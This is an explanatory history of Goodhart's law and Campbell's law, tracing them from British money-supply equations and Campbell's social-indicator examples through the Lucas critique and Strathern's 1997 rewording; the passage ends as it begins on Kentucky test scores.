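# Goodhart's law and Campbell's law: their origins in 1975–1976 and how they spread

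## British monetary policy and Goodhart's remark, 1970 to 1976

Goodhart's law, a remark that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1976, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it, and the more it corrupts the process it monitors. Writers on education, medicine and, lately, artificial intelligence cite both, often as if they were a single law. Goodhart's remark arose from a much narrower problem, an equation for the British money supply that stopped working in 1972 and 1973.

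A statistical regularity is a relationship between two quantities that has held steady in past data. An indicator, or measure, is a number that people read as a sign of something harder to observe. For example, a doctor reads a high temperature as a sign of infection. An indicator becomes a target when an employer, a government or a training procedure rewards someone for reaching a particular value of it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, shows how a genuine regularity can mislead people who rely on it. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably achieve nothing, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

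### An equation for the demand for money

For the Bank of England, the money supply stood where the rings stand in Steele's example. The Bank cared about inflation and the growth of incomes, which no central bank can set directly, and it counted money in two main ways. M1, or narrow money, consisted of cash and current accounts. £M3, or broad money, also took in bank deposits that paid interest. (Many figures from the period are for M3, a slightly wider total that includes British residents' deposits in foreign currency.)

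The demand-for-money function connected money to incomes. It is an estimated equation that uses incomes, prices and interest rates to predict how much money people hold. People with higher incomes hold more money because they have more payments to make. When interest rates rise, people hold less because they forgo more interest on idle balances. If the equation is stable, a central bank can decide how fast incomes should grow, calculate how much money goes with that growth, and adjust interest rates until the money stock reaches that amount. Without a stable equation, it cannot tell whether a jump in the money supply signals inflation or only means that savers have moved funds between accounts.

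The matter became urgent after Britain devalued the pound in 1967 and turned to the International Monetary Fund for support. The Fund set its borrowers ceilings on domestic credit, calculated from a demand-for-money function. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls arriving at the Bank of England from the London School of Economics in 1968 and finding that he was effectively the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory well. Most of the Bank's economists followed the 1959 Radcliffe Report, from an official inquiry, which held that money had many close substitutes and that controlling its quantity was not "a critical factor". The Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether the British demand for money was predictable.

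In 1970 Goodhart and Crockett published *The importance of money*, which fitted equations to quarterly British figures from 1955 to 1969. Their simplest version made the money stock depend on current income and one interest rate. It did badly, because four of the six interest-rate coefficients had the wrong sign, as if people held more money when holding it cost them more. The revised version allowed for delay by assuming that people have a desired amount of money and each quarter close a fixed share of the gap between that amount and what they hold. For M3 the estimated share was about 17 per cent, and the interest-rate effect now had the right sign for every definition of money. In the long run, a rise of a tenth in the short-term interest rate (from 5 to 5.5 per cent, say) went with a fall of about 2 per cent in M3 and about 10 per cent in M1.

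Goodhart remembered this in 1997 as a "quite stable relationship". But in 1970, summing up the British and American studies, he and Crockett had described the association between money and interest rates as "neither particularly strong nor stable". Their M3 figures began in 1963 and covered only 26 quarters. In a related exercise, using money to predict output, they suspected that M3 might owe its good fit to "a chance stability". The authorities had also restricted bank lending throughout those 26 quarters, as they had more or less continuously since 1939, and this turned out to be the main difficulty.

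### The 1971 reform and the surge in £M3

In September 1971 the Bank introduced Competition and Credit Control, a reform that removed the ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the big banks fixed their interest rates. The Bank objected to the ceilings mainly because they made banking less efficient and business increasingly bypassed them. Goodhart's equation supplied another argument. If the demand for money was stable, and fell when interest rates rose, then the Bank could restrain the money supply with interest rates alone. The Treasury was nervous about a credit explosion but gave way after long discussions.

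The Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by its Governor, Gordon Richardson, puts the growth of M3 at about 26 per cent a year in the two years to September 1973, against about 10 per cent for M1. Over the two years, M3 therefore grew by nearly 60 per cent and M1 by about a fifth. In the second half of 1973 the Bank raised its minimum lending rate from 7½ to 13 per cent. No plausible combination of incomes and interest rates in Goodhart's equation could account for such rapid growth in broad money, though the equation for M1 continued to work.

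The most likely reason is a change in how banks set the interest they paid on deposits. The 1970 equations measured the cost of holding money by the return on alternatives, either three-month loans to local authorities or long-dated government stock. This made sense under the cartel, because deposit rates followed the Bank's official rate and depositors had a reason to move their money whenever market rates rose above deposit rates. After 1971 the banks competed for market share and funded new lending by bidding for large deposits at market rates, so a rise in market rates also raised the return on those deposits. Richardson, the Governor, likewise observed that broad money had come to depend more on the gaps between interest rates than on their average level. Current accounts paid no interest before or after the reform, and M1 behaved as it always had.

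Part of the growth in £M3 involved little new spending. The clearest case is "round-tripping", in which a company borrowed from one bank to deposit the money at a higher rate with another. For example, if a large company borrowed £1 million at 10 per cent and deposited it with a bank that was keen to grow and offered 10.5 per cent on large deposits, it would make £5,000 a year. £M3 would rise by £1 million, although nobody had bought anything. M1 would not change, because the money would be in a deposit that paid interest. Goodhart says only that the trade became "(arguably) profitable" for some well-placed borrowers, while Richardson said more firmly that companies had found it profitable. Banks also regained business from the outside lenders that had taken it over while the ceilings were in force, which again raised £M3 without much new spending. Richardson did not estimate how much of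 the surge came from each source.

By the end of 1973 the government wanted slower monetary growth without any further rise in interest rates. This required a return to direct controls, so the Bank devised a new one, the "corset", which restricted the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. Growth in £M3 slowed quickly.

### The Sydney paper and its two wordings

Goodhart noticed that demand-for-money functions performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst was almost always the function for the monetary aggregate the central bank had preferred as its indicator. He used this observation at a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975, where the other overseas guests were the American economists James Tobin and Richard Cooper. The conference volume, which the Reserve Bank dates to 1976, contains two papers by Goodhart.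 According to the Reserve Bank's bibliography, the law first appeared in the one on the 1971 reform, *Problems of Monetary Management*. That paper, reprinted in 1984, describes the attempt to operate the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

According to Goodhart's 1975 sentence, any regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control. His later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, gives this wording as what he said in Sydney and begins the quotation with the words "Goodhart's Law", so the name was his own joke from the start. In his 1997 memoir, he quotes himself differently, as saying that "whenever a government seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity" for purposes of control, "that regularity will collapse". This looks like a paraphrase placed in quotation marks. It omits the qualifier "tend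 to" and refers to a government relying on the regularity, whereas the 1975 sentence mentions only pressure.

Goodhart has never claimed much for either version. In the memoir he calls the law a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation rests on it. The encyclopedia entry describes it as a humorous aside based on "some limited empirical observation". Radix UK's *Big data*, whose author had interviewed him for the book *Tickbox*, quotes him as saying he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his more serious articles.

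Both wordings concern regularities, which the later and more famous version about measures and targets leaves out. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, brings out the difference with a thermostat. It measures the temperature of a room and also targets it, and the temperature remains an excellent measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections likewise stays a good guide for people trying to eliminate smallpox. In both cases the number is the thing they care about, so no link between the number and some further goal can break. Nobody at the Bank cared about £M3 for its own sake. (Davies names the aggregate as M0, where Goodhart has £M3, but the argument is the same for either.)

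### How well the British case fits the law

Economists disagreed about what had gone wrong in 1972 and 1973. Critics argued that the Bank had been lax. In their view, banks created more money than people wished to hold, which an equation for the amount people wish to hold could hardly have predicted. The timing gives this view some support, since most of the surge came before the Bank pushed interest rates up to 13 per cent. So does the later path of inflation, which rose and fell some time after £M3 did. Most British monetarists, the economists who held that money governs inflation, concluded that broad money had been the right thing to watch and that the relationship that mattered, between money and prices, had not collapsed. Batini and Nelson (2005) extend the criticism to two decades of British policy, arguing that officials held nonmonetary theories of inflation and used controls that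 did not act on the monetary base, which is the cash and bank reserves that a central bank issues.

Goodhart accepts that policy was, with hindsight, "far too weak", but he attributes much of the equation's failure to the change of regime. The behaviour of M1 is good evidence for this. If lax policy alone had created the excess money, it should have appeared in current accounts too. It appeared instead in the interest-bearing deposits that banks had just begun to compete for, and it subsided when the corset restricted those deposits, although Richardson thought it hard to tell how much of the slowdown the corset had caused. The two explanations are compatible, since lax policy may well explain much of the boom and inflation, and the reform may well explain the particular way the broad-money equation failed.

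Neither explanation involves anyone gaming a target. Britain published no money target until 1976. The Bank had watched the growth of the aggregates since 1971 and tried to steer it with interest rates, but no banker stood to gain or lose by the £M3 figure. The banks wanted market share and the companies wanted their half a per cent. The 1997 wording therefore suits the episode better than the 1975 one. The authorities relied on a regularity when they took it as a reason to remove the lending ceilings, and removing the ceilings and the cartel destroyed it. Deliberate avoidance came later. By the time the Bank reimposed the corset in 1976, banks had learned to route business around their own balance sheets so that it did not count towards £M3.

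The international pattern is harder to judge. In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart writes of aggregates chosen as targets, but no central bank published a target until Germany's did in 1974, so the memoir's phrase, a preferred "indicator", is more accurate for these years. He also says in the entry that countries tended to choose the aggregate with the most stable record. When the best performer is picked from a few short series, part of its record is luck, so it will tend to do less well later. But this would only make the chosen aggregate about as unstable as the others, so if the preferred functions really did fail worst, there was some other cause as well. Luck in selection also doesn't neatly explain the British case. According to the memoir, the equations for M1 and £M3 had both looked stable, and the Bank preferred £M3 largely because it could trace changes in it to the kinds of credit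 behind them.

### The Lucas critique

The suspicion that monetary control might undermine the conditions it depended on was older than the Sydney paper. Goodhart and Lewis recall in *Michael John Artis*, their memoir of a fellow economist, that Artis made a similar argument early in his career. Lenders had emerged outside the banking system and made the demand for money less stable, and in Artis's scenario tight monetary policy had caused them to emerge.

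The American economist Robert Lucas turned the suspicion into a general argument in 1976. The Lucas critique holds that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour with the policy. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that unemployment obeys the following rule, with every quantity in per cent:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

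Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, perhaps because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods and take on workers. For years inflation has stayed close to 2 per cent, and everyone expects 2 per cent. An economist who studies those years cannot see expectations in the data and will arrive at a simpler equation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

That equation fits the past perfectly, and it seems to imply that the government can bring unemployment down to 3 per cent by accepting inflation of 6 per cent. The government tries this, and at first unemployment does fall to 3 per cent, since 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 3. Then people come to expect 6 per cent inflation and write it into their wage claims. The term in brackets falls to zero and unemployment returns to 5 per cent, with inflation still at 6. Anyone who re-estimated the simple equation would now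 find 8 − 0.5 × inflation.

The rule that included expectations held throughout, and Lucas therefore proposed that economists model how people will respond to a new policy and base their forecasts on relationships that the policy does not alter. Steele sees this remedy as the main difference between Lucas's idea and Goodhart's, which flatly predicts collapse and offers forecasters no way around it. In Britain the deposit rate played the part that expected inflation plays in the example. The main 1970 equations left it out, which did little harm while the cartel kept it in step with the official rate. An equation that included it might have survived the reform, although the data from before 1971 contained little evidence of how depositors behave when banks compete for them.

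Goodhart concedes that his remark, unlike Lucas's argument, had no analysis behind it. He thinks the two share the idea that a change in the method of control changes the behaviour of the people under control, who now have a reason to meet the target. But he regards his law as more general, because it also covers the people who set the target. Authorities that have announced a figure want to show that they hit it, so they may change their own conduct, or look away when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the result, in order to claim a "success". He added this point decades after Sydney, and the events of 1972 and 1973 offer little support for it. The nearest example is the corset, which the Bank used to restrict the same deposits that had swollen £M3 when it was under orders to slow the monetary aggregates without raising interest rates.

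## Campbell's 1976 paper on social indicators, and who came first

Manipulated figures were a central worry for Donald Campbell, though they had played almost no part in the British events of 1972 and 1973. Campbell was a social psychologist at Northwestern University and a founder of evaluation research, the study of whether social programmes work. His law comes from a short section near the end of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which Dartmouth College published in December 1976. Most of the paper is about the design of experiments.

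### Why Campbell needed honest figures

In the mid-1960s, President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes put federal money into schooling, job training and poverty relief, and the first laws required some evaluation of the results. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Campbell complained that most such programmes still ended without an interpretable evaluation. He wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, choose participants by lottery where they could, and drop whatever failed.

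Campbell's main illustration was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths there reached a record 324 in 1955. Governor Abraham Ribicoff imposed severe penalties, deaths fell to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell objected that a governor is most likely to act after an exceptionally bad year, and that the next year is usually more ordinary whatever the governor does. He accepted that the crackdown had some effect only after looking at nine years of figures and at comparable states nearby.

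This kind of analysis depends on accurate records. If Connecticut officials had begun to leave deaths out, the crackdown would have looked like a success whether or not it worked. So Campbell raised the problem of corrupted figures as someone who wanted governments to measure more, and he expected the problem to get worse as numerical evaluation spread.

### Two laws in one sentence

Campbell stated two "pessimistic laws" in one sentence. The first is that the more people use an indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Either can happen without the other, since a clerk can falsify a total without changing the work, and the work can go wrong while the total stays accurate. Campbell offered the laws "at least for the U.S. scene"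 and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

Campbell's comparison of votes and census counts in Chicago concerns only the corruption of the indicator. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Politicians had until recently used the census so little that states went decades without redrawing their electoral districts to match it.

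This is the only case in which Campbell compares a heavily used figure with a little-used one, so it comes closest to testing the words "the more". But he compares how much the public trusts the two figures, and gives no count of the errors in either. In 1969 he had used the census differently, saying he was encouraged that the United States could carry out a count that took seats in Congress away from some states.

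Crime statistics were a plainer example of a corrupted indicator. According to Campbell, President Nixon's campaign against crime mainly changed the crime figures, because police departments recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories. One of his sources, Seidman and Couzens's *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, quoted Campbell's own 1969 warning about "politically motivated changes in record keeping".

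In Soviet factories, production quotas damaged the work itself. Before the authorities set quotas, the value, weight or number of goods had each been a useful summary of a factory's output. Once one of these became the official goal, managers produced whatever raised it most easily. A nail factory made its largest nails if its quota was by weight and its smallest if it was by number. Factories with a quota by value kept to a single product to avoid stopping to retool. Planners could receive accurate tonnage figures and still not know whether builders were getting the nails they needed. Campbell took this as a sign that the problem might be universal, although he had just limited his claim to the United States.

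He found similar distortions in American offices. When managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff rushed through interviews and placed people badly. When managers counted placements instead, the staff concentrated on the applicants easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as "creaming".

The body count in Vietnam supports both claims. The American military introduced it to replace estimates of enemy casualties that were unbelievably high and impossible to check. Soldiers were supposed to count only the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to rate individual units, so units began to seek bodies to count, alongside or instead of holding territory. In a guerrilla war it was often unclear who was a combatant, so a unit could raise its count by killing civilians. Campbell attributes Lieutenant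 William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre of 1968 to the pressure to fill a weekly report. He gives no source for this, and it assumes a lot about one officer's motives. His account of how the count lost its value is easier to accept, because the rule against estimates did not stop soldiers from counting civilians.

### How a burglar earns a lighter sentence

Campbell's most intricate case comes from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's 1966 study of the police. Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of recorded crimes that the police solve, and put heavy pressure on departments with low rates. A department that records 100 burglaries in a year and solves 20 has a clearance rate of 20 per cent.

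The easiest way to improve the rate is to record fewer crimes. If officers don't record 20 of the unsolved burglaries, they have solved 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. Outsiders can hardly detect this, because only the police keep a record of the complaints.

Plea bargaining is a second way to raise the clearance rate. The defendant pleads guilty to a charge and punishment agreed with the prosecutor and the court, which avoids a trial. Campbell thought the practice was probably acceptable in most cases. But a burglar whom the police caught in the act, and whose crime is already among the 20 cleared, has little to offer on that charge. The police still have 80 open files. If he confesses to 15 of those burglaries, the clearance rate rises from 20 to 35 per cent, and in return the police help him get a lighter sentence. If he confesses to 30, the rate reaches 50 per cent and he can expect an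 even lighter sentence.

The punishment therefore falls as the burglar admits to more burglaries, so he loses nothing by admitting to ones he did not commit. Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false. Each false confession closes a file while the real culprit remains free. The clearance rate then counts unsolved crimes as solved, and the courts are lenient to whoever confesses to the most burglaries, so both of Campbell's laws hold.

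### Test scores as the goal of teaching

The schools of Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to give extra teaching to children who were behind. The contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons, and the schools paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreement defined the goal as a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Campbell reports that most people found this scandalous, but the reply shows the flaw in the contract, which tied payment to test scores when the schools wanted pupils to learn.

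He had also heard rumours that programmes elsewhere used subtler methods. Some gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Others taught only the lowest scorers, some of whom had just had a bad day and would do better next time without any teaching, just as Connecticut could expect fewer deaths after its worst year.

Campbell concluded that achievement tests can be a useful guide to what pupils know as long as teachers try to teach the subject broadly. Once a high score becomes "the goal of the teaching process", he argued, the tests lose their value as a guide and also distort the teaching. Applied to measures in general, his point about lost value is close to the maxim that now goes by Goodhart's name, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. The maxim leaves out the harm to the teaching.

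Campbell chose all these cases because something had gone wrong. They are good evidence that decisions based on an indicator can corrupt it, but they do not show how often this happens or whether the damage grows steadily with use. The American cost-of-living index is an awkward exception. Campbell lists it among the indicators that seem "relatively immune to distortion", although it was already a regular part of political decisions.

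### Remedies, and Ridgway's doubt about one of them

Campbell wanted researchers to find out why the cost-of-living index and the census had resisted corruption so well. He also wanted them to study how corruption comes to light, so that governments could build the same checks into new programmes. In Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered the coaching, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog.

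In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, a paper he wrote for two talks in 1971, Campbell described the safeguards that surround voting, such as lists of eligible voters, signed records of who has voted, poll watchers from rival parties, and recounts. Election authorities had added these over time to stop particular abuses, which had arisen because votes mattered. He expected public opinion surveys to need similar protection once governments relied on them.

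Campbell also proposed that evaluators assess policies rather than individual administrators, because people whose careers are at stake will sabotage the figures. This addresses the cause of the problem in most of his cases, where someone used the number to rate a police department, a contractor, a factory or a battalion. It would be hard to adopt in full, though, since governments also need to know which contractors to pay.

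Campbell noted that many commentators, including himself, expected several imperfect indicators to be safer than one, but that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) examined how organisations measure their staff. According to the accounting professor James R. Martin's summary of the argument, people judged on several measures have to decide for themselves whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and they can relieve the pressure to improve on one by putting less effort into the rest. An organisation can settle the trade-off by combining the measures into one weighted score, but when the US Air Force did this, the results included tension, low morale and antagonism between crews.

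Ridgway's objection is strongest when the people being measured know all the measures in advance. A factory manager with quotas for both the weight and the number of nails will look for the mix that scores best. In 1969, Campbell suggested letting the political opposition add its own indicators and having both parties audit the records. Managers would find it harder to prepare for a figure that their critics choose and collect.

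### Who came first

Ridgway had already described much of what Campbell and Goodhart are famous for. His examples include employment interviewers who hurried because their managers counted interviews, and investigators with a quota of eight cases a month who picked quick ones as the month ended and left urgent ones waiting. He also warned that people tend to treat any measure, even one meant only for information, as a definition of what matters in their job. He was not the first to describe the problem. Joseph Berliner's study of Soviet business had appeared earlier in 1956, and later reviews pair Ridgway with work by Robert Merton from 1940 and Chris Argyris from 1952. Who first stated the problem as a law is still disputed.

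Jeffery Rodamar argued that Campbell came first in a 2018 article, "There ought to be a law! Campbell versus Goodhart". According to the online note *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, his case rests on talks that Campbell gave in May and October 1974, with precursors from about 1969. Goodhart spoke in Sydney in July 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, said only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that Campbell was first.

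The earlier papers contain parts of Campbell's law but do not state the full law. In 1969 Campbell predicted that officials would change their record keeping for political reasons once the public used their records as indicators. A page or so later he added that the use of social indicators would tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action". He did not connect the two points or say that the damage grows as an indicator is used more.

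The 1971 paper comes closer, with a warning that indicators are likely to "change in validity once they become foci of social decisionmaking". But Campbell had not yet decided which way they would change. Records under public scrutiny, he wrote, "may be better kept, or more defensively and biasedly kept". He proposed an experiment to find out, in which researchers would copy the records of half the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and return a year later to compare them with the records of agencies that nobody had visited. The 1976 paper gives the pessimistic answer and mentions no such experiment. (The 1971 paper stayed unpublished until 1991 and the printed text cites a work from 1974, so some of its wording may be later than the talks.)

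The case for May 1974 depends on a note in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which says that Campbell presented "a version" of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary. In the published text he still addresses "you listeners" and asks them to judge whether the same problems would arise in their own countries, so much of it probably goes back to that talk. But he also cites a seminar held in September 1974, so he revised the paper after the talk and could have added the sentence containing the laws then. The reference list dates one of his own articles "probably 1975", which he is unlikely to have written after that year ended. He therefore probably finished most of the paper at least a year before it appeared, and perhaps before Goodhart spoke in Sydney.

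On this evidence, Campbell probably formulated his law first, but Goodhart was probably first in print, since the Sydney volume is dated 1976 and Campbell's paper came out that December. Campbell cited nothing by Goodhart, which fits the usual view that the two men worked independently.

Goodhart and Campbell also made different claims. Goodhart's regularity broke down without anyone cheating, whereas Campbell wrote about people who have a reason to falsify a figure or distort their work to suit it. Most people who cite Goodhart's law now have Campbell's claim in mind.

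## How the remark became a general maxim about measures and targets, 1980 to the 2020s

Goodhart's name gradually became attached to this broader claim, beginning with the money supply. Between 1976 and 1987 British governments published targets for its growth, mostly for £M3, the aggregate whose equation had failed in 1972 and 1973.

### The £M3 targets

In July 1976, Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, announced the first target, which was for M3 to grow by about 12 per cent in 1976–77. The pound lost about a quarter of its value in 1976. In December, as Britain agreed terms with the International Monetary Fund, Healey gave a range of 9 to 13 per cent for £M3. Hotson (2010), who worked under Goodhart at the Bank of England from 1978, reports in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that Healey later wrote that he had published the targets largely to placate the financial markets.

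Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, elected in 1979, made £M3 the centre of its economic policy. The *Medium-Term Financial Strategy*, which it launched with the Budget of March 1980, set a range of 7 to 11 per cent for the first year and planned to bring monetary growth down to about 6 per cent by 1983–84. £M3 grew by 17.9 per cent in 1980–81. The Budget speech in Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, lowered the range to 6 to 10 per cent, and growth came out at 14.7 per cent. For 1982–83 the government raised the range to 8 to 12 per cent, and growth of 11.8 per cent just fitted inside it. (The growth figures, from a written answer in Hansard (1991), run by financial year and the targets covered slightly different periods, but the first two misses are too large for this to matter.)

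Inflation, meanwhile, fell as the government wanted, from a peak of 22 per cent in May 1980 to below 10 per cent in April 1982 and about 3 per cent in late 1986, when £M3 was again growing fast. Ministers began to discount £M3 within months of launching the strategy. In July 1980 they cut interest rates from 17 to 16 per cent although £M3 was far above its range. Hotson recalls that Gordon Richardson, the Bank's Governor, justified the cut by saying that if you see frost on the trees and your garden thermometer shows a warm day, you conclude that the thermometer is broken.

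Richardson's successor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, explained what had broken the link between £M3 and spending in an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*. £M3 had met only two of its last six annual targets, and the government had raised one of those two, for 1982–83. Incomes had grown faster than broad money for most of the period from the war to 1979, but since 1980 broad money had grown about 4 per cent a year faster than incomes. The government had abolished exchange controls in 1979, which let banks escape the corset by routing business abroad, and it scrapped the corset in 1980. Banks then moved into mortgages and competed harder for deposits. Accounts that paid no interest or required seven days' notice fell from 71 per cent of the big London banks' deposits in 1980 to 41 per cent by 1985. As in 1972, people had better reasons to keep savings in the bank, so £M3 could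 grow without a matching rise in spending.

This was a poor demonstration of Goodhart's law, because the relationship had failed before the government based its strategy on it. Two of Hotson's colleagues reported in 1977 that they could find no simple equation for the demand for M3. *The 1981 Budget*, a historical study, finds that the link between £M3 and inflation had broken down by the end of the 1970s, while the link between M1 and incomes had survived. Officials still chose broad money because government borrowing was one source of its growth, so a target for £M3 was also a limit on public spending.

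M1 was no better as a demonstration of Goodhart's law. By 1982 a Bank economist had concluded that the equations for M1 were also "useless for policy", and Hotson attributes the breakdown to structural changes such as the payment of interest on current accounts. The government extended its target range to M1 only in the Budget of March 1982, according to Hansard (1982). M1 had therefore failed much as £M3 had, despite having almost no history as a target, and changes in banking are the simplest explanation for both failures.

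The law fits overfunding, a practice of the early 1980s, much better. When a pension fund buys a government bond, it pays out of its bank deposit, and £M3 falls. Governments usually sell enough bonds to cover their deficits, but the British authorities sold more than that to hold £M3 down. If the deficit was £10 billion and they sold £12 billion of bonds, £M3 would end the year £2 billion lower than if sales had matched the deficit, even if banks were lending as freely as before. The authorities had a respectable motive, since higher interest rates did little to reduce borrowing in the short run. But overfunding is close to what Goodhart later described, an authority adjusting its own conduct to meet its own target. Nigel Lawson, by then Chancellor, announced the end of overfunding in 1985. £M3 began to overshoot, and in October he suspended the target.

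### The law in the newspapers

By this time Goodhart was a minor celebrity in the financial press. The Spectator's *Chatty Old Lady* (1984) had passed on a remark by "the sardonic Charles Goodhart" after the money supply jumped by an extra 2 per cent in a month. In March 1986 Lawson revived the £M3 target with a range of 11 to 15 per cent, well above the ranges of 1980 and 1981. (Hotson dates this range to March 1987, apparently a slip, since he also says that the 1987 Budget set no target for broad money.)

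The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) appeared that same month, to mark Goodhart's move from the Bank to the London School of Economics and a City directorship. It credited him with teaching that a statistic which is accurate when used for observation will become misleading once it is used for control. The prime example was £M3. The columnist added that, since nobody would pay attention to Lawson's "ludicrous target", Goodhart's law implied that £M3 would now become "as good as gold". £M3 grew by 18.8 per cent in 1986–87 and missed even Lawson's target range.

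The columnist's joke replaced Goodhart's regularity, which involves two quantities, with a single statistic that can be true or false. It appeared ten years before the academic rewording that usually gets the credit for this change.

In his 1986 lecture, Leigh-Pemberton made a different point that came close to the later maxim. He called the word "target" unfortunate because it suggested that hitting the number was "an end in itself", and he asked whether to drop the broad-money target altogether. Bruce-Gardyne (1986), in *Conversion on the road to Loughborough*, compared the broad-money measure £M3 to the ashes of a former lover that the Governor had kept on his mantelpiece. The government published no further target for £M3 after the 1987 Budget.

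### Hoskin and Strathern

Keith Hoskin, who studied the history of accounting and examinations, extended Goodhart's law beyond economics. His 1996 essay *The 'awful idea of accountability'* gives the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He calls it one of the "overriding laws of our times" and considers it inescapable because he sees it as a consequence of accountability, the modern practice of making people answer for measured results.

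The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on Hoskin's history a year later in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Cambridge developed its formal examinations in the eighteenth century, and in 1792 a reformer proposed marking every answer with a number so that examiners could rank the candidates. People could then aim for a particular mark, and one student's result became a standard for what the next ought to achieve.

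Strathern thought that British universities were now being examined themselves. One official exercise inspected how each department organised its teaching, with little attention to what the students knew. Another graded research but also gave credit for a good "research culture", on the assumption that such a culture produces good research. Strathern compared this to giving exam candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

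The famous sentence comes in her discussion of examinations: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She attributes the idea to Hoskin, who she says named it after Goodhart's observation on monetary control. In her next sentence, which people rarely quote, she gives the example of the 2.1, the upper second-class degree that many British employers ask for. The more students expect to get a 2.1, the less it distinguishes between them.

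Neither Goodhart nor Campbell made this point. Suppose that 40 students in 100 get a 2.1 or better one year, and 90 in 100 do so some years later. An employer who requires a 2.1 could rule out 60 of the first group but only ten of the second. This would be true whether examiners had become lenient, students had learned to cram, or teaching had improved and all 90 deserved the grade. In the last case, the grade is accurate for every student and the target has done only good, but the grade is less useful for choosing between them.

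Strathern's sentence was short and general, and it spread under Goodhart's name. On a Cambridge web page, McIntyre (2000) called it a more succinct and general statement of Goodhart's law, but still credited both Strathern and Hoskin. Kay (2012), in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, credited only Goodhart, who "suggested that any measure adopted as a target loses the information content" that made it seem relevant. Goodhart has not objected. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he writes that Strathern "restated the same concept" and cites Wikipedia for Hoskin's role.

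### What the rewording changed

The four claims that now travel together under one or two names differ in almost every respect.

| | What fails | Who acts | Why | How strong the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart (1975) | A statistical regularity, such as the one linking money to incomes and interest rates | Whoever applies pressure for control; in Britain, the monetary authorities | He gave no reason | It "will tend to collapse" |
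| Campbell (1976) | The indicator, and the process it monitors | People whom others judge by the indicator | They gain by falsifying the figure or bending their work to suit it | The damage grows with use; offered for the United States, on mostly anecdotal evidence |
| Lucas (1976) | Forecasts based on relationships from an earlier policy | Households and firms | They revise their plans when the policy changes | Any change of policy will "systematically alter" the relationships |
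| Strathern (1997) | A measure, as a way of telling performances apart | Students, teachers and universities | Everyone comes to expect the target result | It "ceases to be a good measure", without exception |

An economist can test Goodhart's sentence by fitting the equation for money before and after the change of policy and seeing whether it still predicts. Strathern's version names only the measure, and "good" has no definite meaning until someone says what the measure is for. A 2.1 degree may be a bad way to rank graduates but a good sign that a graduate can write an essay. Readers supply the missing purpose themselves, which helps to explain why the maxim seems to apply to police work, hospitals and banking.

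The rewording also removed the hedge. "Tend to collapse" allows for the many regularities that survive. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, published by Unintended Consequences, quotes a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Places where people washed their hands more had less infectious disease. Governments then made food workers wash their hands and taught children to do it, and the correlation still holds. Smith concludes that the 1975 wording is "obviously false". This is a harsh criticism of that wording, which includes "tend to", but would be a fair one of the version with "ceases". The correlation survived because washing hands prevents infection, whereas the wedding rings in Steele's example don't cause births.

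### Test scores in Kentucky

A researcher testing the maxim needs a second measure of the same goal, one that nobody has a reason to distort. Kentucky had such a measure in the 1990s. From 1992 the state ran its own tests and rewarded schools with cash or threatened them with sanctions, depending on how much their scores rose. Samples of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test on which no school's money depended.

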